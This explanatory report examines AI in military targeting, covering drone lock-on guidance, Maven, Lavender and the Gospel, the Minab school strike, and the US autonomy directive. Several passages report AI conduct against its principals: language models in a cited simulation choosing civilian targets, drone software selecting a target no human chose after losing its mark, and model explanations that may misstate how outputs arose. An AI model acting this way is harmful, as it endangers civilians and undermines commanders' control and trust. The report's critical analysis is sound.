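The target may also surrender. UNITED24 Media, citing the British military broadcaster Forces News, reports that some systems can lock on to people as well as vehicles. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier as saying he saw only drones on the battlefield until he surrendered. A soldier in that position may be able to signal surrender only through the drone's camera, and if the link is down, no one will see his raised hands. Software that tracks his outline will not break off the attack unless someone has designed it to recognise the gesture. The ICRC's example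 of the two soldiers suggests that recognising it would be difficult.

The legal duty to cancel applies when it "becomes apparent" that an attack would be unlawful, but the pilot can't find this out after the link fails. It would be odd if losing the link made the attack easier to justify, so the more sensible reading is that the pilot has to take more care before locking on and consider what could plausibly enter the scene in the next 20 or 100 seconds. A truck on an empty road near the front is a much safer choice than the same truck approaching a village.

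Fibre-optic drones trail a thin cable instead of using radio, so jamming does not cut the pilot off. According to CEPA, these simpler drones still dominated the battlefield while units waited for better AI guidance. An army that wants to be able to call off an attack therefore has at least one practical alternative to AI guidance, although the cable can break and limits where the drone can fly.

### When the software loses the target

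A truck that drives under trees raises a different problem, because the drone can no longer see what the pilot marked. In its simplest form, a tracker stores a small picture of the target and looks for the best match in each new video frame, close to where the target was a moment earlier. As long as the truck stays in view, this keeps the drone on the same object. Once it disappears, the designer has several options. The drone can:

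- fly to the place where the truck vanished
- abandon the attack
- predict where the truck will emerge and look for it there
- search a wider area for anything that resembles it.

With the last option, the drone may attack something no human chose. If the truck was moving at 15 metres a second, it could be up to 75 metres away after 5 seconds and up to 300 metres away after 20 seconds, which makes the search area in open country 16 times as large. If the truck has instead stopped under the trees, and the software has a one-in-ten chance of mistaking each similar vehicle for it, the chance of at least one false match is 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) with four such vehicles in the search area and 65% with ten.

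If a drone switches to a different truck after its pilot marks a target, the change might make no legal difference in a military convoy, where all the trucks may be lawful targets. But if civilian trucks share the road, the drone could kill someone the pilot never saw.

The software's freedom depends on what it looks for. If it accepts only the marked truck, identified by its own features and likely position, it is carrying out the pilot's decision, though perhaps badly. If it accepts any truck, the pilot has in effect chosen only a type of target, and the machine selects the individual one. By the ICRC's definition, the drone is then working as an autonomous weapon, even though a human marked something at the start. The definition agreed in Geneva also depends on whether humans determined the target.

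Some current systems seem to fall between following a person's mark and choosing the target themselves. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his guidance system has a memory trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that if he places his mark off the car during the approach, the system moves it onto the car (Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). He mentions a distance of two to three kilometres, probably between the drone and the car. The correction does what he wants when there is one car on an empty road, but if two cars were close together, the software would have to choose between them, and a pilot whose link had failed would not know which one it had picked.

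An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a drone that searches much more widely. Its operator guides it to the right area, and after the link fails, it begins "searching for and identifying" the target on its own. The expert warns that an error on a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops. Another analyst in the article, Oleksii Hetman, says such software compares camera images with stored examples but does not understand the situation as an operator would.

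Designers can limit the risk by keeping the search short and the area small, setting a high standard for a match, and making the drone abandon the attack by default. Each limit will waste some drones that would have found the right target. To judge whether the limits are well chosen, a buyer would need tests in which the marked vehicle disappears among similar ones, and a count of how often the drone hits the wrong one.

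### An old kind of weapon, or one software update from a new kind

Armies have long used weapons that nobody can recall after firing. An artillery shell may fly for half a minute, and its crew cannot stop it if a bus drives into the target area. The gunner of a Javelin, an American anti-tank missile in service since the 1990s, locks the seeker onto a vehicle before launch and can then take cover while the missile guides itself. States generally treat such missiles as guided weapons, not autonomous ones. On this view, a drone with a target lock is a cheap, slow version of a guided missile, and the law already covers it. The drone's pilot may even know more about the target than a Javelin gunner would, because he has watched it up close through the drone's camera.

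The comparison is persuasive for a drone that follows one marked object and stops its pursuit when it loses track of that object. In El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, says that humans remain significantly involved in using all current systems, especially in choosing the target. CSIS likewise found that most Ukrainian systems did not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own.

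The objection is that the human's role depends on software that its makers keep changing. New versions of the software took NORDA from 400 to 2,000 metres. The Fourth Law has a five-step plan that begins with terminal guidance and adds bomb release, automatic targeting, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that once the first three are combined, a pilot will only need to launch the drone and set a point on the map. The drone would then find and attack a target in radio silence, without anyone marking it.

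Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, is already closer to this. Its module automatically detects targets and locks onto them from one kilometre away, according to CSIS. It can recognise infantry, tanks, minivans and civilian cars, among other things. The company is working on a version that flies, detects and attacks independently. Recognising civilian cars could help a drone avoid them, but a drone could also be set to attack any category it recognises.

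Ukraine's raid on Russian airbases in June 2025 may already have gone further than a target lock. Ukraine said that when some drones lost their signal, they continued along planned routes and their warheads went off automatically on detecting their targets, according to Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*. It is unclear from the public account whether planners had assigned each drone a particular parked aircraft, in which case humans had still chosen the targets, or whether a drone could strike any bomber it recognised, in which case the software made the final selection. Parked bombers on a military airfield are about the easiest case for such software, because they stand still, have a distinctive shape and are rarely next to civilians.

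Whether a drone with a lock-on switch is comparable to a guided weapon therefore depends on its software and settings. Two drones with the same camera and computer can look identical even if only one needs a person to mark the target. An inspector would have to examine the software version and test what the drone does without a mark or after losing its target.

Ukraine says that a human must decide on any strike, but according to CSIS it has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, which makes the policy harder to check. Euromaidan Press quotes Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, as predicting that by 2027 humans will be partly or fully out of decisions about which targets to engage.

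## Maven, Lavender and the Gospel: software that recommends targets

A rifle sight or a drone lock finishes an attack after a person has picked the target. Software at a headquarters works earlier, searching far more data than people could read and proposing targets for a human to approve. The American Maven Smart System has helped US forces strike thousands of targets in Iran, and Israel has used two such systems, Lavender and the Gospel, in Gaza. All three count as decision-support systems because people order the attacks, but critics doubt that those people still decide very much.

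### How data become a proposed target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives an example from the satellite company Maxar, whose technology chief estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Google worked on the project at first but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, an American data company, then became the main contractor. Its Maven Smart System turns data into targets roughly as follows:

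1. The system collects data. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents.
2. Image-recognition models find possible targets and draw yellow boxes around them. Analysts can confirm or correct the labels.
3. The software shows the detections on a map, together with friendly forces and civilian populations.
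4. A user selects a detection as a target. The software then ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, for example by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. The user orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result.

The system can also send a human's decision to fire directly to a weapon, according to *Project Maven* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article. Palantir later added language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. Users can ask them questions in ordinary language, and the models can look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest what to do next.

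Lavender works from records about people. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed the system. According to the investigation, Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Israel's intelligence Unit 8200 had described such a method in a 2021 book, under a pen name. Signs that raise a score could include sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones. But civilians can show the same signs, since a militant's cousin may share a chat group with him and people who flee their homes often lose their phones.

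The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other facilities to bomb. The Conversation describes a third system, called Where's Daddy?, which tracks the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home, often to their families. A mistake by Lavender can therefore lead to an attack on a household.

### Maven's growth, and a route to the soldier

Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that a new contract in May 2024 was meant to bring Maven to thousands of users at five of the military's main commands. A year later Maven had more than 20,000 users. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September. The number of users thus took about six months to double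 before the Iran war and about eight months afterwards.

Only some of these people choose targets. The Marine Corps, which opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, also uses it for routine situation reports (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Other users track supplies. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered Maven to be made a permanent programme with stable funding, according to a letter seen by Reuters, whose report Free Malaysia Today carried (*Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, 2026).

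Maven's proposed targets could in principle reach a soldier's headset. Most of the connections already exist, though no public account describes a Maven target appearing in a soldier's view. Marines at any level of command can now get Maven accounts, and Palantir's software is also part of the data layer of the Army's new command system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays a DefenseScoop report. The prototype of that system is built on Lattice, which also feeds Anduril's headsets.

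A soldier who received such a mark would know even less than a staff officer about where it came from. The label might read "command post" without showing that an analyst chose those words ten years earlier.

### How fast the strikes on Iran went

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have since given several totals for the targets that US forces struck with Maven's help.

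| Period | Targets struck | Average interval between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours (CSIS) | more than 1,000 | less than 1.5 minutes |
| First 96 hours (Terrill) | more than 2,000 | less than 3 minutes |
| First 38 days (Harper) | 13,000 | about 4 minutes |

These intervals are not review times, because many people can review targets at once and planners had probably chosen many of them before the war. The average attention per target depends on the number of reviewers:

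attention per target = reviewers × hours worked ÷ targets.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people worked 12 hours each to review a total of 1,000 targets, each target would get an average of about 14 minutes of one person's time, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the work. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets in Iran, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the actual time spent.

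Supporters say Maven saves time without weakening judgement. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, argued in March 2026 that before such software, people spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. By those figures, a target that took 100 minutes of work got 3 minutes of analysis. With the tenfold increase in speed that CSIS reports from image recognition, the work would take 10 minutes, which still leaves room for at least 3 minutes of analysis.

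An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that language models add a further fivefold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total falls to 2 minutes. People would then have to spend less time on analysis or leave part of it to the software. Cukor's percentages are only a rough recollection, but they suggest that an army can speed up targeting a great deal by removing clerical work, and that beyond some point, going faster requires people to do less of the analysis.

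### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what outsiders know comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in October 2026. NDTV summarises Bloomberg's findings.

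The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 it had separate entrances and was walled off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. American analysts noticed changes at the site in 2019, but they recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

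The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. An image of that age should have shown the pitch, so either the age is approximate or the military's image was less clear than the commercial one.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or contradictory intelligence. In their paper on the West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues call this form of automation bias an error of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Officials also blamed cuts in the teams that protect civilians, and a White House order for an overwhelming assault that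 left less time to finalise targets.

None of this establishes that software chose to attack a school. According to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when (The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because a human could have approved the recommendation after seeing only the wrong label that the software had taken from the database.

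A short independent check might have prevented the strike. If looking at a recent image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes about 167 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 14 analysts. That is a small effort for the US military, which suggests that the problem, more than a lack of time, was that nobody had the job of checking. Palantir has since built software tools that search the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it, which may also help prevent such mistakes.

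A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The attacker has a duty to verify targets and cannot transfer that duty to a software supplier.

### Lavender: 37,000 people and 20 seconds

The main source on Lavender is the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers. All had served in the war in Gaza and worked directly with AI that generated targets, according to the investigation reprinted by Progressive Hub. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and their homes as possible targets (*‘Lavender’*).

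Early in the war, officers had general approval to adopt Lavender's lists without examining its reasons or the raw intelligence. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one officer said that people usually spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the marked person was male. The investigation put Lavender's error rate at about 10%, based on the army's check of a few hundred marked people.

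The Israeli military rejected this account. Fortune (2024) reported that the military told the Guardian, with which +972 had shared its findings, that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one. The military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

Citing a later investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues also write that the account of decisions in seconds was probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use instead reflected the level of confidence that commanders accepted. Both explanations could be true, since commanders could have accepted a low score and also hurried the reviews. Without the army's approval records, outsiders cannot know how long reviews usually took. The 20 seconds may also have covered only one step, with more time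 later for planning the strike.

If the reported figures are right, reviewing the whole list would have taken

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours.

Ten officers could have reviewed everyone on the list in less than three working days. At half an hour per person, they would have needed almost eight months without a day off. Not everyone on the list necessarily came up for an attack, so the real total was probably smaller.

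If 10% of Lavender's marks were wrong, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The 5% in the earlier example of 1,000 people was a false-alarm rate, not the share of marks that were wrong, so Lavender's marks would have been far more reliable than the marks in that example. But Gaza had more than two million residents, so marking one in 600 of those who were not militants would have produced that many errors.

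Checking a target's sex removes only the women among the civilians Lavender wrongly marked. A program trained to find militants would mostly confuse them with men who have similar contacts and habits, and this check would leave nearly all those men on the list. If Lavender had marked civilians at random, the check would remove about half of them.

We can infer much less from the Gospel's figures about how much attention each target gets. The Conversation reports that the Gospel can produce 100 targets a day, and one former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". But a high output does not prove that the review is careless, since 20 analysts working eight hours a day could give each of 100 targets more than an hour and a half of one person's time.

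### Can quick approval make a recommender autonomous?

Critics argue that human approval matters only if the human might have refused. Suppose an officer approves every man the software proposes and no women. The army could replace him with a filter that removes women, connect the list to its weapons, and attack the same people. That system would be an autonomous weapon by any definition, and it seems odd to call the first one a mere aid when the results are identical.

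The usual reply is that the software only recommends targets, and a person must order each attack. That person can refuse, ask for more evidence or notice that a list has started to include ambulance drivers. A commander can also lengthen the reviews without changing the software. On this view, if officers approved names in 20 seconds, the fault lay with the army's instructions, not Lavender. Kahn and colleagues similarly describe over-reliance as human error, unless an army's procedures tell operators to follow the machine without thinking.

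Defenders add that people working without AI also attack the wrong targets. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had misidentified the building and their databases still placed the embassy at its old address. The close resemblance to Minab suggests that an outdated database is dangerous with or without AI.

That comparison is fair for a single strike, but it leaves out the number of strikes. Suppose people without software choose 100 targets a day and get 5% wrong, while people with software choose 1,000 and get 2% wrong. The second group is more accurate, yet it makes 20 wrong attacks a day instead of 5. If software raises the number of strikes tenfold, the error rate has to fall to a tenth to keep the number of wrong attacks the same. An army might answer that striking faster shortens a war, which could save civilians, but that claim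 is hard to test.

The critics are right about the effect of approving targets without scrutiny, though such a system does not fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, as its defenders say. The existing law of armed conflict applies whether or not the system counts as autonomous, and an officer who checks only a person's sex has not done everything feasible to verify the target. The classification matters more for rules that apply only to autonomous weapons, because an army could avoid them by having a person approve every target without scrutiny.

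### Claude and the dispute over autonomous weapons

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic centered on a contractual rule of this kind. Anthropic's language model Claude supplied Maven's language functions, and CSIS cites press reports that US forces used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. The reports do not establish what Claude contributed to any particular strike.

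Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use, and argued that a private supplier should not decide how the military operates. The talks broke down. On 27 February 2026, a day before the war began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries (Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026).

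Two courts have since disagreed, though they applied different laws. In August a federal judge in California called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on a parallel designation. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block tasks the military considered authorised, and considered the company's good intentions irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

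Seventeen former national security officials urged the appeals court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would discourage other developers from setting limits (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing. As of 20 November the full court had not decided whether to grant one, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

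The Pentagon's argument is partly persuasive, since a military can't easily rely on a tool that might refuse a task during a war. Anthropic can answer that a supplier knows the limits of its own product and that the Pentagon had accepted the same terms in 2025. But even if Anthropic wins, its restriction would not stop Claude from helping to propose targets that humans approve, no matter how quickly they approve them. Preventing careless approval would require a contract term written for that purpose.

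### When a language model does the interpreting

The Pentagon has also made agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX to use their models on classified networks, and it is unclear which of them will replace Claude in Maven. The choice could affect what the software recommends. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three commercial models play national leaders in 90 simulated crises. All three sometimes selected civilian targets. LLaMA 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The expected civilian casualties per action rose by about two thirds from the early turns to the late ones.

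These models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. The study compares the models only with one another, so it cannot show that they are worse than human planners. It does show that an army changing its supplier should first test which targets the new model chooses, even if both models answer factual questions equally well.

AI agents would take over more of the work. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon promises agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (quoted in Davidovic 2026, *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*). In Davidovic's example, a commander says a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks which one. An agent could break the question into smaller tasks, send a drone for a closer look and select which sensors to rely on. It would then name a truck after detecting, on three cameras, a little blue that matches the hostage's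 clothes.

A commander who wanted to attack the other trucks would be relying on a long series of choices he never saw. He could check the final picture, but could not easily check the sensor reading the agent discarded or the drone it sent elsewhere. Davidovic argues that such agents take over initiative (deciding what to look for next) and interpretation (deciding what the data mean), so human judgement at the end has little effect. She concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents to combine data or manage battles when lives are at stake.

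Commanders, however, have always depended on other people's interpretations. Relying on an AI agent may be less different than Davidovic suggests if the agent keeps a record of its actions and a second person has time to read it. But a staff officer can explain why he ignored a report and can be punished for lying about it, while a language model's explanation of its output may not describe how it produced that output. Davidovic also acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have progressed with such agents, and that no public evidence shows Anduril's Lattice is built around one.

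### Rules for decision support

Few rules deal with decision support itself. The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. This covers both weapons and systems that recommend targets, but the resolution contains no specific instructions for targeting officers. The non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, is a little more precise. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias.

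The ICRC expects more of the individual, holding that humans must determine for themselves whether an attack is lawful. By that standard, an officer with 20 seconds and no access to the evidence could hardly approve a target. Kahn and colleagues cite legal scholars such as Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, who warn that poorly introduced systems could turn officers into passive recipients of the software's output. Automation bias also comes up in the Geneva negotiations, but only in connection with autonomous weapons.

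Davidovic thinks it would be unrealistic to ban language-model agents for combining data and managing battles. Inspectors would also struggle to enforce a ban, because the only difference between an agent that sorts supply reports and one that sorts targets may be their instructions. Drinkall proposes standard tests before deployment. These would be easier to agree on than a ban, but they would measure only the model, not the people who use it.

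A more direct rule would test the approvals. An army could slip known mistakes into the list of proposed targets, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic, and count how many the reviewers reject before any weapon is assigned. If they catch 45 out of 50, the human step adds a lot of protection, but if they catch only 2, the system is effectively autonomous. The army would learn this without waiting for an inquiry into a real strike. Each proposal could also show when someone last verified the target and from what evidence. In Minab, the reviewer might have seen from such a date that the label was years old.

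## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and the ATLAS tank-targeting project

In February 2019 the US Army asked companies and universities for help with a new targeting system for tanks and other fighting vehicles. It called the project the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS). By October 2020 it had replaced "Automated" with "Aided". The choice of word matters because Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons but exempts those meant to attack only targets an operator has selected.

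### From "automated" to "aided"

The original notice asked for "autonomous target acquisition technology" that would work with a vehicle's fire control, the equipment that aims its gun. The Army wanted vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times as fast as crews did by hand, according to Sophos News' *US Army clarifies its killer robot plans* (2019). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Quartz he was deeply concerned.

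Tucker (2019) reported in *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* that the Army soon began revising the notice to stress that it would follow Pentagon policy, and drafted talking points. According to Boing Boing, the new text said that autonomous functions would remain subject to Directive 3000.09 and promised an evaluation of every use of machine learning in the project. Gizmodo's *Army Assures Public That Robot Tank System Adheres to AI Murder Policy* calls this a disclaimer, and the Army apparently left the original request unchanged. Futurism reported that an official denied that "we're putting the machine in a position to kill anybody".

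The revision therefore added a promise to comply with a policy but did not narrow what the machine would do. The policy does not rule out autonomous weapons either. The directive does not require a human to decide on every use of lethal force, although Army Technology wrote that it does.

Public descriptions of ATLAS are short on detail. They imply roughly this sequence:

1. Sensors search the terrain, and software detects a possible target.
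2. The software identifies it, for example as a tank.
3. The fire control aims the gun.
4. The gunner decides whether to fire, and fires.

Futurism's *The Military Wants to Build Deadly AI-Controlled Tanks* sums this up as everything except pulling the trigger. It is unclear who selected the target. A gunner who picks one of five marked vehicles has selected it himself, but if the gun already points at one of them when he looks at the screen, the software has in practice selected it for him.

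As with Maven, the speed target could leave people less time to judge. Suppose a crew needs 30 seconds for each target and spends 6 of them judging what it is and whether to fire. Tripling the speed leaves 10 seconds per target. If the crew still spends 6 seconds on judgment, the software has to cut the time for everything else from 24 seconds to 4.

The Army kept this goal after it changed the name. In an Army video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, Thompson (2020) describes a system that automates manual tasks and lets crews engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. Two Army development centres were still working on ATLAS at that point. It is unclear whether it ever became part of a vehicle in service.

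### What a weapon can do and what its makers intend

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, notes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the first major revision came in January 2023. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

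The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version had "a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists. Dropping "human" changes little, because the new text defines an operator as a person.

| Category | Main feature | Example with a tank gun |
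|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Its makers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected | The gun fires only at a vehicle the gunner has chosen |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | It can select and attack targets alone, but an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable | The gun fires at vehicles it finds unless the gunner stops it |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | It can select and attack targets alone, and nobody is able to step in | An unmanned vehicle fires while out of radio contact |

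The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select its targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected. The first definition depends on the weapon's capability and the second on its intended use, so a weapon that could choose its own targets, but that the Army intends to use only with a gunner's approval, seems to meet both.

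Under the directive, semi-autonomous weapons may use software for most of an attack. Its examples include software that shows possible targets to an operator, times the shot or guides a munition to a selected target. These examples cover a weapon whose sight adds cues, the SMASH rifle sight and a drone with a target lock.

The operator may also select a specific group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a type of tank. By this rule, a drone that loses its marked truck and then attacks any similar truck has selected a target itself. For missiles that lock on after launch, the directive relies on crews to fire them so that the seeker will probably find only the selected targets in its field of view. The same missile could therefore count as semi-autonomous over an empty desert but be hard to classify over a busy road.

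### A gunner who always agrees

If a system like ATLAS ranks the vehicles it has found, aims at the first and waits for the gunner to fire, the directive treats it as semi-autonomous because he keeps control over the decision, even if he fires every time. If the gun fired unless he stopped it, it would be an autonomous weapon under supervision, although it would attack the same vehicles if he never stopped it. Army Technology wrote that operators could "veto" what the machine proposed, which could describe either design.

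The directive probably permits the ranking as long as the gunner has to approve the result. Its examples of permitted functions include "cuing potential targets to operators" and "prioritizing selected targets". They don't expressly include ranking candidates before anyone has selected them, but the list is open-ended.

Constant agreement also does not prove that the gunner has stopped judging the software's suggestions. If 99% of the first suggestions are right, a gunner who checks each one perfectly has a 61% chance of finding nothing to reject in 50 engagements (0.99⁵⁰). If only 90% are right, that chance falls to about 0.5%, and 50 approvals in a row are strong evidence that he isn't checking. An army therefore needs to know the software's error rate to interpret the gunner's record.

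Other parts of the directive do apply to the gunner. Makers must design both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The services must certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgement, and whoever fires must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war. A design that gives the gunner two seconds and a blurred picture arguably breaches the directive, whatever the weapon's category. If he has enough time and a clear picture but never looks, the design may well comply, because it has to allow judgement but cannot make him use it.

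### Why the standard is flexible

The Pentagon has never set a fixed level of human judgement. The United States told the Geneva expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare and even the function within a weapon. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to decide, while planners of an air strike may have days, so a rule strict enough for the planners would leave the ship undefended.

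Competition is another reason. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States may feel compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine without publishing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous ones. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

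Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems of these weapons, and many campaigners want a requirement of meaningful human control instead. Different weapons probably need different levels of human judgement, but the Pentagon could publish a minimum for each type, such as how much time a tank gunner must have to look at a vehicle before the gun will fire. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a given level was appropriate.

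### Which weapons go to senior officials

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before the military puts it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials check that the design allows human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that the weapon will break off an attack or request operator input if it can't stay within the intended time and area.

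Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which their makers intend them to act autonomously
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people on board against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment
- supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again by targeting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

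Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the second exemption when it protects a base from missiles. The 2003 shootdowns show that such weapons can still kill friendly aircrew. A tank gun that finds and attacks enemy tanks by itself would need approval, since it isn't intercepting an attack.

Critics can object that the first exemption lets a nearly autonomous weapon avoid review by the senior officials. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. An order may be enough to remove the last human step from such a weapon. The working group on autonomous weapons advises on whether a system needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to make clear who makes that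 decision.

Under the directive, a weapon with a built-in autonomous mode is not exempt merely because it also has a semi-autonomous one. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests and a legal review, and officials are supposed to document why an exemption applies. But no official outside the service that wants the weapon has to examine whether the gunner will really be able to exercise judgment.

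It is hard to know how much the senior review adds. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, and that in 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still disclosing little. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

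Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the 2023 text had turned a vague process into one officials could follow. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warns that the directive could facilitate autonomous weapons instead of controlling them. Both may be right, because developers are more likely to propose an autonomous weapon if they know how to get it approved.

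### When an update brings a weapon back

A fielded targeting aid goes back for senior review if a change turns it into an autonomous weapon that is not exempt. Smaller changes generally do not trigger this review, even if they reduce the gunner's role.

| Change to a semi-autonomous tank weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| The software recognises the same vehicles more reliably | No |
| The software begins to mark people as well as vehicles | No |
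| The gun turns to the software's first choice before the gunner has looked | No, as long as he must still select the target |
| The gun fires unless the gunner stops it | Yes, unless the Army intends this only for an exempt kind of defence |

The rules are stricter for autonomous weapons that have already passed the senior review. They need another if their algorithms, missions, surroundings or types of target change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. An approved autonomous weapon that began to target people would probably need a new review, while a semi-autonomous one could gain the same ability without any senior official reviewing it. The legal review, however, covers modifications to both kinds.

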